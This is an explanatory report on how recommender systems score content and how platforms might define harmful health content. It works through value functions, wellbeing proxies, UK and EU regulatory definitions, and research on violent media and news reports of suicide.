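# Defining the health harms of recommended content and choosing measures of user wellbeing

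## How a recommender system ranks content, and what a wellbeing proxy is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user. Social media feeds, video apps, music services and many news sites depend on one. The system usually works without a search query, using what the person watched and clicked before and what similar people did. Someone who watched two videos about losing weight last night may therefore find five more in the app this morning.

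Those five videos are harmless or even useful for most viewers, but they may harm some. A company that wants to address this has to define which content harms health. It also has to choose something measurable to stand in for the absence of harm, which nobody can observe across hundreds of millions of people. Both the definition and the measure have to work inside a ranking system, which limits the options.

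### From candidates to a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified design that many large systems share. It starts with a pool of items, sometimes billions, after moderation has removed whatever breaks the platform's rules. A fast, rough search called candidate generation cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand items that might suit the user. The ranking stage predicts how the user would respond to each candidate and turns those predictions into a score. Many systems then re-rank the highest-scoring items by comparing them with one another, for instance to stop a single topic from filling the screen.

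X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its code, so its recommender system is unusually easy to describe. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the "For You" feed through that code in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. The system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts that its models match to the user's interests. It scores them, filters out posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes the rest with adverts. A weight-loss video can be excluded at any of these stages. A measure of wellbeing would most naturally be included in the score, because that is where the platform trades one consideration off against another.

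### The value function

The formula that combines the predictions into a score is the value function (engineers also say "value model"). In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j \, p_j(c)$$

Here *c* is a candidate item, *p<sub>j</sub>(c)* is the predicted probability that this user takes action *j* on it, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight the platform gives that action. Some predictions are amounts, such as seconds of viewing, rather than probabilities. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for Instagram's feed, where the late ranking stage scores a few hundred candidates each time a user asks for posts. Instagram's full formula also multiplies some groups of terms together. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which is based on a workshop with people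 from seven large platforms, reports that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of additional terms or adjustments.

The example below compares two weight-loss videos on three user actions. Video A is a calm cooking lesson, and Video B is a before-and-after clip that people argue about in the replies. The probabilities are invented, but the weights are X's. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. It also notes that X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

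| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A (cooking lesson) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.345 | 0.260 |
| Video B (before-and-after clip) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.475 | 0.220 |

With the older reply weight of 13.5, video A scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 1.0 × 0.06 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.345. Video B ranks higher with 0.475, even though the viewer is predicted to be three times as likely to like or repost A. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 and the other weights and the predictions stay the same, A ranks first. The two videos tie at a reply weight of 7.

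The ranking therefore depends heavily on who sets the weights and how. According to Chen and colleagues, Instagram tunes them through live experiments against a few company-wide metrics, and engineers can deploy a new term within hours and withdraw it as quickly because the value function is a formula rather than a trained model. Platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out. Outsiders may know the formula without knowing its weights. In the 2025 version of X's code, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live system relied on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release.

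### Why wellbeing needs a proxy

The worked example includes no measure of the viewer's health. To add one, the platform would need a wellbeing number for each pairing of viewer and video before the viewer has seen the video. Platforms can predict clicks this way because they log enormous numbers of them, each tied to one person and one item, and can train a model on those records.

Wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life is going, is hard to measure. Stray and colleagues note that there is little consensus on how to define it and that it has many components, including physical health, relationships and a sense of purpose. Psychologists measure subjective wellbeing with questionnaires that ask people how far they agree with statements like "The conditions of my life are excellent". Few users will answer such questions, and nobody will answer them after every video. Even with perfect answers,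 it would be hard to tell which videos, if any, had affected a person's wellbeing. Someone whose mood sinks in March may have watched thousands of videos since January, and events outside the app also affect their mood.

Platforms therefore use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for something one cares about but cannot measure directly or at scale. Engagement, meaning any action a user takes on an item, is already a proxy. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour in the normal course of use that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. The correlation can be poor. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop, gives the example of early news recommenders, which treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article. Clickbait attracts clicks to articles that readers don't value. More recently,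 Ziv Epstein and colleagues compared 715 X users' feeds with their stated values. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), X was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they clashed with a user's values than if they matched them.

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. The share of videos watched to the end has very little construct validity as a measure of wellbeing, because people also finish videos that upset them. A proxy with decent validity can lose that validity once a system starts to optimise for the proxy, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

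Adding a proxy to the ranking is technically easy. Suppose the platform asks a sample of viewers whether a video was worth their time, trains a model to predict everyone else's answer, and gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. If the predicted chance of a yes is 0.6 for the cooking lesson and 0.3 for the before-and-after clip, the lesson gains 0.30 and the clip 0.15. The lesson now leads by 0.645 to 0.625, even at the old reply weight of 13.5. Choosing a weight doesn't settle whether "worth my time" has much to do with health. A term added this late can also only reorder what the earlier stages fetched. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested re-ranking by users' values on posts already filtered for engagement, and suggests for this reason that a change earlier in the pipeline could reshape the feed more.

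Cunningham and colleagues sort the measures that platforms use into six kinds. The examples here come from the weight-loss feed.

| Signal | What it is | Example | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | How often a user chooses to come back | Days this month on which the viewer opened the app | A person |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Watching a diet video to the end, or replying to it | A person and an item |
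| Quality score | A score given to an item regardless of who views it | A rating of how accurate the diet advice is | An item |
| Item-level survey | A question about one piece of content | "Was this video worth your time?" | A person and an item |
| User-level survey | A question about overall experience, attitudes or health | "How satisfied are you with your life?" | A person |
| User control | A setting or button that changes what the user sees | "See less like this" | A person, often an item too |

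The last column matters because the value function needs a prediction for each video. A model can predict engagement, a quality score or a survey answer for a video the viewer hasn't seen, so all of these can go into the value function. Retention and user-level surveys describe a person over days or months. A platform can learn that a change to the feed changed these measures, but it doesn't have a life-satisfaction score for each video.

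### Experiments, holdouts and effect sizes

Platforms run randomised experiments, or A/B tests, to learn whether a change to the ranking had any effect. Software randomly assigns each user to a treatment group, which gets the new ranking, or a control group, which keeps the old one. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, and any later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change.

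These tests typically last between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with staff from 15 platforms. Participants also said that a ranking change on social media can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. To measure slower effects, a company can use a holdout, in which it keeps a random group of users off a change for months or years and compares them with everyone who got it. Often the group misses a series of changes, so the team learns their combined effect but has trouble telling which ones mattered.

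For counts such as sessions (visits to the app), companies report effects as percentages, and very small ones matter to them. Chen and colleagues describe an Instagram ranking term that won approval on a 0.066% rise in sessions. Survey scales have no natural unit, so researchers usually divide by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers across people:

$$\text{effect in SD} = \frac{\text{treatment mean} - \text{control mean}}{\text{SD of the control group}}$$

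Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. If life satisfaction runs from 0 to 10 with an SD of 2, an effect of 0.05 SD is a tenth of a point. It would move someone from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 52nd.

Detecting effects that small takes many respondents. By the standard calculation, an experiment with two equal groups needs roughly 6,300 respondents in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and roughly 157,000 in each for 0.01 SD. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a large academic experiment that re-ranked people's feeds, had 2,729 people in its control group and 6,980 in treatment. A simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect an effect of about 0.06 SD, and adjusting for people's earlier answers would make smaller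 effects detectable.

Some users can be harmed even when the average effect is tiny. An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could mean an effect of 0.5 on one user in ten and none on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which many people can watch without trouble, though a feed full of them could affect someone with an eating disorder far more.

### Four levels at which a platform can optimise a measure

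Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things that "we optimise for wellbeing" can mean. A wellbeing measure may be a company goal, which is an aggregate number that a team or the whole firm tries to move, such as daily users, revenue or the prevalence of rule-breaking content. The company may use the measure in a holdout comparison to judge a team's work over six to twelve months. Managers may check it, along with other results, in a launch test, usually one or two weeks long, before they ship a feature. Or the ranking formula may include a weighted prediction of the measure.

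A measure that suits one level can be useless at another. A life-satisfaction survey is a reasonable company goal, and it can work in a holdout with enough respondents. But it will nearly always show no detectable change in a two-week launch test, and it can't be used in the ranking formula. The predicted chance that a viewer taps "see less like this" fits easily into the formula because it is available for every video. The number of taps, however, would be a bad company goal, since the company could reduce it by hiding the button.

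Short-term results can also differ from long-term ones. Sigerson and colleagues' participants broadly agreed that short and long experiments usually point in the same direction. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. But the exceptions Sigerson and colleagues list include changes to content quality signals, and many attempts to demote harmful health content would be changes of this kind. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, and the biggest effect came from switching off those aimed at clickbait and at pages stuffed with adverts. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A two-week launch test based on activity would probably have counted against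 the quality terms.

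## Choosing a definition of harmful content

A ranking term that demotes harmful health content needs a rule for deciding which content is harmful, and several incompatible rules are in use. British law lists categories of content, while EU law starts from effects on health. Researchers have asked users what harmed them, and safety professionals have compiled taxonomies. One international group wants the communities that suffer most from online abuse to write the definitions. The before-and-after weight-loss clip from the worked example is harmful under some of these rules and acceptable under others.

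### The UK's list of categories

The Online Safety Act 2023 gives search engines and services with user-posted content duties towards children, some of which concern content that is legal but harmful. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Act. The Act defines harm as physical or psychological harm. Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks* (2025) explains that harm can come from one piece of content or build up over many, and that it can be indirect, as when a child sees something and then mistreats other children.

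| Class | What it contains | Duty on a social media service |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority content | Pornography, and content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders | Run proportionate systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering it |
| Priority content | Abuse, incitement to hatred, bullying, serious violence, dangerous stunts, harmful substances | Protect children in the age groups at risk |
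| Non-designated content | Any other kind that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children" | Protect children in the age groups at risk |

These duties concern children only. A service may let adults share pro-eating-disorder material if its own rules allow it, unless the material breaks the criminal law, for instance by intentionally encouraging serious self-harm.

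The main category of harmful content to consider for weight-loss videos is eating disorder content. Under Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), a video promotes an eating disorder if it portrays the illness or its associated behaviours as positive, even unintentionally. The category includes glamorised images of extreme thinness and instructions for extreme dieting or exercise. It excludes helpline posts, religious fasting, and personal accounts of illness without details that a viewer could copy. Ofcom also tells services to consider context, including hashtags, sounds, comments and what they know about the person who posted, so a reviewer who sees only the video may classify it wrongly.

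The non-designated class is there for whatever Parliament didn't list. Ofcom's *Protecting children from harms online* (2025), the regulator's decision after a public consultation, gives a three-step test:

1. Define a specific kind of potentially harmful content.
2. Ask whether it presents a material risk of significant harm.
3. Ask whether an appreciable number of children are at risk.

If the evidence fails at step 2, the assessor can narrow the definition and try again. "Appreciable" has no numerical threshold. The Act's explanatory notes rule out content that may affect only one child or very few, but they don't require a very large group. Ofcom gives children with mental health disorders as an example of a large enough group.

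The Act also excludes some risks from this class, including any that arise from the safety or quality of goods shown in the content. A video selling slimming tablets that may be unsafe might therefore fall outside the class, but it could still be priority content if it encourages people to take a physically harmful substance.

Platforms write their own rules as lists too. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) reviewed these rules and found that YouTube listed eating disorders under "harmful or dangerous content" and Facebook listed suicide and self-injury under "safety". A reviewer can apply a list without knowing who is watching, which makes it practical but poorly suited to content that harms only some viewers.

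### How Ofcom narrowed two categories

Ofcom has so far identified two kinds of non-designated content, and it substantially changed the wording of both. In *Protecting children from harms online* (2024), its May consultation document, Ofcom proposed "body image content" and "depressive content". It thought that body image content might contribute to low self-esteem and extreme dieting, and that depressive content might worsen depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. But it considered the evidence incomplete, so it asked for specific examples linked to significant harm and for evidence that this content differed from what the Act already covered.

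Much of the criticism was about how broad the definitions were. Google called both categories nebulous and subjective. Meta worried that they would also cover positive posts about bodies and responsible discussion of mental health. Scotland's children's commissioner pointed out that bodybuilding content can promote both fitness and disordered eating. The eating disorder charity Beat wanted broader coverage on some points, asking Ofcom to include content that promotes body comparison, as well as edited images that don't disclose the editing.

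| 2024 proposal | April 2025 definition | What the new wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Body image content | "content that shames or otherwise stigmatises body types or physical features" | Images of an ideal body that don't stigmatise any other body |
| Depressive content | "content that promotes depression, hopelessness or despair" | Posts by children looking for support or company, and most educational articles |

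Ofcom expected the narrower wording to catch less harmless content and to be easier for services to apply. It also didn't think the research supported including pictures that merely show an ideal, though it accepted that research links body dissatisfaction to specific kinds of content. Ofcom put extreme dieting and fitness regimes under eating disorder content instead. The distinction matters for a weight-loss feed because a long run of flattering "after" photographs contains no shaming.

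Respondents also disagreed about how much proof a new category needs. The child protection charity NSPCC thought the threshold too high, and the Children's Commissioner for England wanted services to treat suspect content as harmful until proven safe. Google wanted a clear link to significant harm. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objected to the reliance on qualitative data. Ofcom kept its standard, which combines correlational studies with interviews and expert judgement, and argued that experiments would mean deliberately exposing children to harmful content. This is a good objection to experiments that show children more of it, but a much weaker one to an experiment that shows a random group less of it than they would otherwise see.

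The categories may soon change again. In February 2026 Ofcom issued its *Call for evidence* (2026) for the first of the reports on harmful content that it must publish at least every three years. It planned to consider moving both kinds into one of the stricter classes, according to *Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) in October. James Baker (2026) of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, interpreted the report as an attempt to give depression content priority status. Ofcom plans to revise its register by January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

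### Effects on health: Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the "systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year. The Act does not list harmful health content. Its health clause covers actual or foreseeable negative effects on "the protection of public health and minors" and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". Other clauses cover illegal content, fundamental rights (including freedom of expression), elections and public security. The assessment must consider how the recommender system influences these risks, and Article 35 requires reasonable and proportionate measures to reduce them.

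This definition protects adults as well as children, and it isn't limited to content. A recital in the Act mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions, whereas Ofcom considers addictive design to be outside the UK Act except where it affects how much harmful content children encounter. Article 34 can also cover a feed made up entirely of videos that don't fall under any list of prohibited content, if the feed as a whole damages people's health.

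A platform can't use Article 34 to classify a video. "Serious negative consequences", like life satisfaction, describe a person rather than a piece of content, so the platform still needs a category of content it can count and evidence that seeing more of it leads to those consequences. The Article also sets no threshold for "serious", and the company makes the first assessment of its own service.

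### Harm as users report it

A third option is to ask people what harmed them. Revealing Reality's *How people are harmed online*, which Ofcom commissioned and published in 2022, reports interviews with 55 adults. Thirty-six said legal content or contact online had harmed them significantly, and ten said the same of material the researchers believed to be illegal. The other nine had encountered similar things but felt unharmed.

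The interviews tested a three-part model. A hazard is content or contact that could cause harm. A risk factor makes that harm more or less likely. Harm is the negative consequence for the person. In this model, the weight-loss clip is a hazard, and the risk factors might include a viewer's mental health, the support she has from friends, and the other videos in her feed. Revealing Reality found no risk factor that increased the risk in every case.

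The distinction is useful when reading surveys, which often count hazards. In Ofcom's survey of January 2025, 59% of 13- to 17-year-olds reported encountering potentially harmful content in the previous four weeks. That figure counts everyone who remembered seeing such content, whether or not it harmed them.

Defining harm by self-report allows for the same video affecting people differently, and it can reveal harms that no regulator has thought of. But Revealing Reality acknowledges that some people don't know they have been harmed, and that others don't know why, for example because they can't see how an algorithm shaped their feed. Participants recognised harm from a single incident much more easily than harm from accumulated exposure, even though accumulated exposure appeared to cause the most severe cases. The problem is worse with eating disorders, because someone in the early stages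 of one might well describe diet videos as the most helpful thing in the app.

The sample can't show how common harm is, because the researchers deliberately recruited people with bad experiences. It is better evidence about how harm happens than about which content a platform should demote.

### Taxonomies and severity scales

The Integrity Institute's *All Harms* briefly defines 47 online harms, from malware and identity theft to harassment. The Institute is a professional organisation for people who work on platform safety. The entries most relevant to health are health misinformation, the amplification of self-harm, and incentives for dangerous behaviour. None of the definitions mentions eating disorders or body image.

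The entries are also of different types. Hate speech is a kind of content, confirmation bias is a habit of mind, and a filter bubble is something a recommender system produces, so a reviewer couldn't sort videos into the 47 categories. The list is more useful for checking what a team's own policy has overlooked and for finding design features that make a harm more likely.

It doesn't rank the harms by severity, which a platform must do before deciding how strongly to demote something or what to review first. The UK's classes amount to a rough severity scale, although the evidence test is much the same for each. According to Pinsent Masons, a minister who wants to add a kind of content to either priority class must find a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. For the primary class, the minister must also judge that the stricter duties are appropriate.

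A finer scale could run from 0 to 1. Knott and colleagues suggest one for terrorist content, noting that labellers can compare two items and say which is worse, and that the platform can average their ratings when they disagree. But averaging is risky when the disagreement is systematic. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding International Perceptions of the Severity of Harmful Content Online*, surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity rose roughly exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, but the countries differed significantly over which content was worse. A single global score would hide those differences. Such ratings also measure how bad people think a kind of content is, which may be a poor guide to how much damage it does.

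### Definitions written by communities

Knott and colleagues propose that communities in each country should define harmful content, and that those who suffer the most harm should have the most say. They wrote their report for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative, and tried the method in New Zealand. In June 2021 they held a meeting with people from Māori, Pasifika, faith-based, ethnic, refugee and migrant communities, along with government and civil society, and covered participants' costs. Many participants said they had already contributed to several consultations on the subject, often unpaid, and that each one had started from scratch. The team responded by collecting four years of earlier submissions before the next round.

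By November 2021 the project, which covered hate, abuse and disinformation, had recommendations about process but no definition that a platform could apply. For weight-loss content, the equivalent group would presumably include people who have had an eating disorder and people who face abuse about their weight. They wouldn't always agree, since a recovery diary that supports one person can set another back.

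Health also raises a problem of expertise, which the report illustrates with water fluoridation. New Plymouth's council voted to end fluoridation in 2011 after a one-day tribunal. Hamilton's did the same in 2013, by seven votes to one, although two earlier referendums had suggested widespread public support for fluoridation. Knott and colleagues connect such outcomes with weak majorities, where most people favour a measure but few feel strongly about it. They suggest an independent, scientifically literate arbiter to comment on factual claims. This division of labour seems sensible, since a community is the best authority on what its members find harmful but has no special authority on medical facts.

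### Health misinformation

Most of the content discussed so far can cause harm whether or not it is true. An accurate calorie count, for example, can harm someone with an eating disorder as easily as an inaccurate one. Accuracy matters for health misinformation, which Integrity Institute's *Health Misinformation* defines as "inaccurate claims, unsupported opinions or conspiracy theories about health" that cause personal and public harm. A reviewer therefore has to establish both that a claim is wrong or unsupported and that it causes harm.

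Both questions can be hard to answer, and the answer to the factual one can change. The Integrity Institute points to COVID-19, when medical consensus shifted quickly on several subjects. In March 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not recommend masks for healthy people in public, but in early April it began recommending face coverings. A platform that had labelled pro-mask videos as misinformation in March would have been suppressing official advice a few weeks later. A misinformation label should therefore record the exact claim, the authority the reviewer relied on and the date, so that the platform can find and recheck the affected videos when the guidance changes. A separate label for unsettled claims also helps.

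Personal testimony is also hard to classify. Platforms commonly exempt accounts of people's own medical experience from their rules, and according to the Integrity Institute, anti-vaccine advocates exploit this by presenting their claims as personal stories. Someone who says "I drank this tea and lost ten kilos" may likewise be reporting two true facts, while leaving viewers to conclude falsely that the tea caused the weight loss. But if a platform drops the exemption, it silences patients who are describing real side effects.

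The UK's list has no category for misinformation. A false health claim counts only if it fits a listed category, such as harmful substances, or passes the non-designated test. The Integrity Institute prefers to address misinformation through design, by mixing authoritative material on a topic into feeds about it and showing where media came from. These measures don't require someone to judge every video, but someone still has to decide which sources are authoritative.

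### The free-expression objection

Broad definitions can suppress lawful speech, including posts by the people the rules are meant to protect. The suicide prevention charity Samaritans told Ofcom that children need to reach out for support and share their experiences, and that censoring those with poor mental health could add to stigma and worsen their health. Snap raised a similar concern about music that expresses negative feelings. Baker illustrated the risk to art by posting Henry Wallis's painting *The Death of Chatterton*, which shows a young poet dead in an attic, under a mock Ofcom notice.

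Ofcom's main reply is that it has narrowed the definition, as described above. Under the 2025 version, a post counts as harmful depression content only if it encourages depression, hopelessness or despair, or portrays them as positive, which a plea for help doesn't do. Ofcom also publishes examples of acceptable content, such as lists of reasons to recover from an eating disorder. It adds that calling content harmful to children doesn't mean a service should take it down, and that services must have particular regard to freedom of expression when they choose safety measures.

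This answers much of the objection, but recovery content remains difficult. Because promotion can be unintentional, a sincere recovery post may count as eating disorder content if it includes a "before" picture showing emaciation or lists specific weights. Harmful comments can create a risk even if the post itself is fine. Ofcom also accepts that some art will fall within its definition of depression content.

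As a compromise, Samaritans suggested leaving such content available but no longer promoting it at scale, which suits a recommender system well. People who follow the author can still see the post. The author loses much less than if the post were removed, but someone who posts to find others with the same illness depends on recommendations to reach them.

### One clip under five definitions

Suppose the before-and-after clip shows two photographs of an adult, taken six months apart. The person isn't extremely thin in either. The caption calls the earlier body "lazy", and the voiceover credits a herbal tea for the change. The app is about to recommend the clip to a 15-year-old.

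| Definition | Result for this clip | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| UK categories | Probably body stigma content, because of the caption. Probably not eating disorder content | A neutral caption, or hashtags that pro-eating-disorder groups use |
| Effects on health (Article 34) | No verdict on a single clip. The platform must assess what recommending many such clips does to minors and to wellbeing | Evidence about the size of the effect |
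| User-reported harm | Harmful if the viewer says that it hurt her | A different viewer, or the same viewer at a worse time |
| Taxonomy of harms | Health misinformation, if the claim about the tea is wrong and causes harm. No obvious entry for the photographs | A change in the evidence about the tea |
| Community definition | Unknown until a community has discussed such clips. People with experience of eating disorders might object most to the paired photographs | Who takes part |

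The definitions apply to different parts of the clip. If the creator deleted the word "lazy", the clip would probably be acceptable under the UK categories, but it would still contain the misleading claim about the tea. Even the UK result is uncertain, because Ofcom's examples of eating disorder content include before-and-after weight-loss transformations alongside images of extreme thinness. Careful reviewers could disagree about whether an ordinary transformation belongs with them.

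### Criteria for choosing

First, different people must get the same answer when they apply the definition. A company can test this cheaply by having several reviewers separately classify the same few hundred videos. Narrow categories with worked examples should produce the most agreement. Google and TikTok complained to Ofcom about definitions that depend on contextual judgement, and the clip above suggests their complaint has some merit. Article 34 and self-reports will fail this test because neither is a rule for sorting videos. They are more useful for checking whether the sorting has helped anyone.

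A definition should also name the injury it is meant to prevent and the people at risk, so that evidence can show whether it is wrong. Ofcom's test for non-designated content does this reasonably well, and Ofcom used it to drop images of ideal bodies as a category when it judged the evidence too weak. "Unhealthy content" or "negative content" would fail because no finding could show that the label was wrong. User reports and community meetings are good sources of new categories, which a platform can define narrowly and test.

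The law partly determines who defines harmful content. A very large platform with British and European users has to work with the Online Safety Act and Article 34 of the Digital Services Act. Where it has discretion, it should settle in advance who can change the definition, what evidence they need, and who hears creators' complaints. Parliament's categories have democratic authority but are slow to change. A company can revise its own policy quickly, but it profits from some of the content the policy covers.

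The last criterion is the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a video is harmful, *C<sub>miss</sub>* the cost of leaving a harmful video in the feed, and *C<sub>false</sub>* the cost of acting against a harmless one. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss is larger than the expected cost of a false alarm:

$$p \, C_{miss} > (1-p) \, C_{false} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false} + C_{miss}}$$

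Suppose, using invented numbers, that missing a harmful video does 4 units of harm and wrongly demoting a harmless one does 1. The platform should then demote any video with more than a 20% chance of being harmful. If wrongly removing a video does 12 units of harm, because a support group loses its posts altogether, removal makes sense only above 75%. A company can therefore use a broader definition of harmful content for demotion than for removal. It could also use a lower threshold for viewers known to be vulnerable, since missing a harmful video would hurt them more.

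Wrongful removals can increase quickly when a company changes how it applies a definition. Knott and colleagues report that YouTube relied more on automated moderation early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the number of videos it removed doubled in the second quarter of 2020. The company found the rate of wrongful removals unacceptable and increased the number of human moderators again.

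## Checking the definition against research on media effects

A definition that names an injury implies that the content causes it, which research can test. Researchers have done so for violent games, news about suicide, a television series and pictures of thin bodies. The results differ a good deal by type of content, so evidence that one type is harmful does not justify restricting another.

### How to test a category

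A good test of whether before-and-after weight-loss clips damage viewers' health needs an outcome that is an injury, or at least a well-established step towards one. It also needs enough people to detect a small effect, and a comparison group that spends the same amount of time on other videos, because otherwise the result may reflect time on the phone. If harm appears, the next step is to test different kinds of clips separately, since those with shaming captions might account for all of it.

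No single study design can establish cause, cover the gravest harms and measure real habits. Randomised experiments give the best evidence about cause, but researchers can ethically test only brief exposure and mild outcomes, such as a worse mood. Time-series studies can cover the gravest harm by comparing deaths across a whole country before and after an event, but they don't show which of the people who died had seen the content. Longitudinal surveys, which question the same people repeatedly over months or years, measure real habits, but heavy viewers may have differed from everyone else at the start.

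Studies with different designs also report results in different units. Experiments usually give a difference measured in standard deviations (SD). Surveys often give a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure associated with variation in the other, so *r* = 0.10 corresponds to 1%. Studies of deaths give a rate ratio, where 1.13 means 13% more deaths than expected.

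### Violent media

The dispute over violent video games has lasted almost four decades. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Craig Anderson and colleagues pooled the results of experiments, cross-sectional surveys (which question people once) and longitudinal studies. According to the summary in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, they concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and for reduced empathy. Prescott and colleagues later pooled only longitudinal studies. After adjusting for other influences, they found a correlation of 0.078 between playing violent games and later aggression, which they considered a meaningful long-term relationship.

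Christopher Ferguson has long argued the opposite. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships...*, pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.059 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.084). They had preregistered 0.10 as the smallest correlation they would treat as practically meaningful. They also scored each study on practices such as using a standard measure of aggression and asking more than one person about the child. In the studies that followed more of these practices, the correlation was 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Studies with longer follow-up found slightly smaller effects, which is hard to reconcile with harm that accumulates.

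The two longitudinal estimates are nearly the same, corresponding to 0.6% and 0.35% of the variation in aggression. Much of the argument is about whether an effect of that size matters, and opinions vary widely. One reviewer of the paper by Drummond and colleagues wanted the threshold for an effect that matters set at about 0.04, and another wanted about 0.2. Researchers on Anderson's side reply that when the typical effect is small, some studies will miss it. The disagreement about study quality is more substantive, because a correlation that shrinks as methods improve may not be an effect of the games. But a party to the dispute chose which practices counted as good, and the figure of 0.012 came from an exploratory analysis.

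*Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* avoided some of these problems by registering its analysis in advance, surveying a nationally representative sample of British adolescents, classifying games by official age ratings and asking carers about the children's behaviour. It found no link between violent games and aggression. The study was designed to detect a correlation of 0.20, in line with an earlier cross-sectional estimate of 0.21, so its result is evidence against the larger estimates but provides little evidence about one of 0.06.

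These studies don't settle whether a feed of violent videos harms the person watching, because they are about games and measure aggression towards others. A platform that restricts footage of real violence to protect children from distress needs evidence about whether such footage distresses them.

### News reports of suicide

The evidence on suicide reporting is stronger, partly because it concerns deaths. Researchers call a rise in suicides after media coverage the Werther effect, named after Goethe's 1774 novel. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies that compared suicides before and after news reports. Its main results are based on the 20 studies with a moderate risk of bias.

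| Type of report | Studies | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Typical follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide of a celebrity | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) for all suicides | 28 days |
| Celebrity's suicide method given | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) for suicides by that method | 28 days |
| Any report about suicide | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) for each extra article | 1 day |

The results varied a lot between studies, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. Still, imitation would produce the larger rise in deaths by the reported method, which is hard to explain by a general worsening of the national mood.

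The last row is weaker evidence of safety than it looks because it gives the change per article, usually over a single day. If the effects multiplied across articles, the range for ten extra articles would be from 3% fewer suicides to 8% more. The row also combines reports that might do harm with reports that might help. It doesn't support treating every mention of suicide as harmful, but particular kinds of report could still be dangerous.

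Some coverage seems to help people at risk of suicide. This is called the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is talked out of suicide. In *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022) obtained individual data from eight randomised trials. In each trial, some participants saw a story about someone coping with a suicidal crisis and the others saw comparable material unrelated to suicide. The main analysis used six of the trials and included the 569 participants who had some vulnerability to suicide and answered the follow-up questions. Suicidal thoughts were 0.22 SD lower among those who had seen the stories (95% interval 0.04 to 0.39). The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help.

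These are randomised comparisons, which the Werther studies lack. But they measured suicidal thoughts up to four weeks later, and a drop in those may not mean fewer deaths. After registering the study, the team also decided to base the main analysis on vulnerable people, although that is the group a platform should worry about most.

Short posts on social media may work in a similar way. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (Arendt, Till and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 354 people. Some saw posts modelled on the Instagram account of Kevin Hines, who survived a suicide attempt and now writes and speaks about recovery. MedUni Vienna's *social media posts can reduce suicidal thoughts* reports that the posts had a preventive effect in vulnerable participants.

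Suicide is therefore too broad a category for a ranking rule. Demoting the whole topic would hide posts that seem to help as well as posts that seem to do harm. The evidence supports a narrower rule against describing methods, caution with posts about celebrity deaths, and an exemption for stories of coping.

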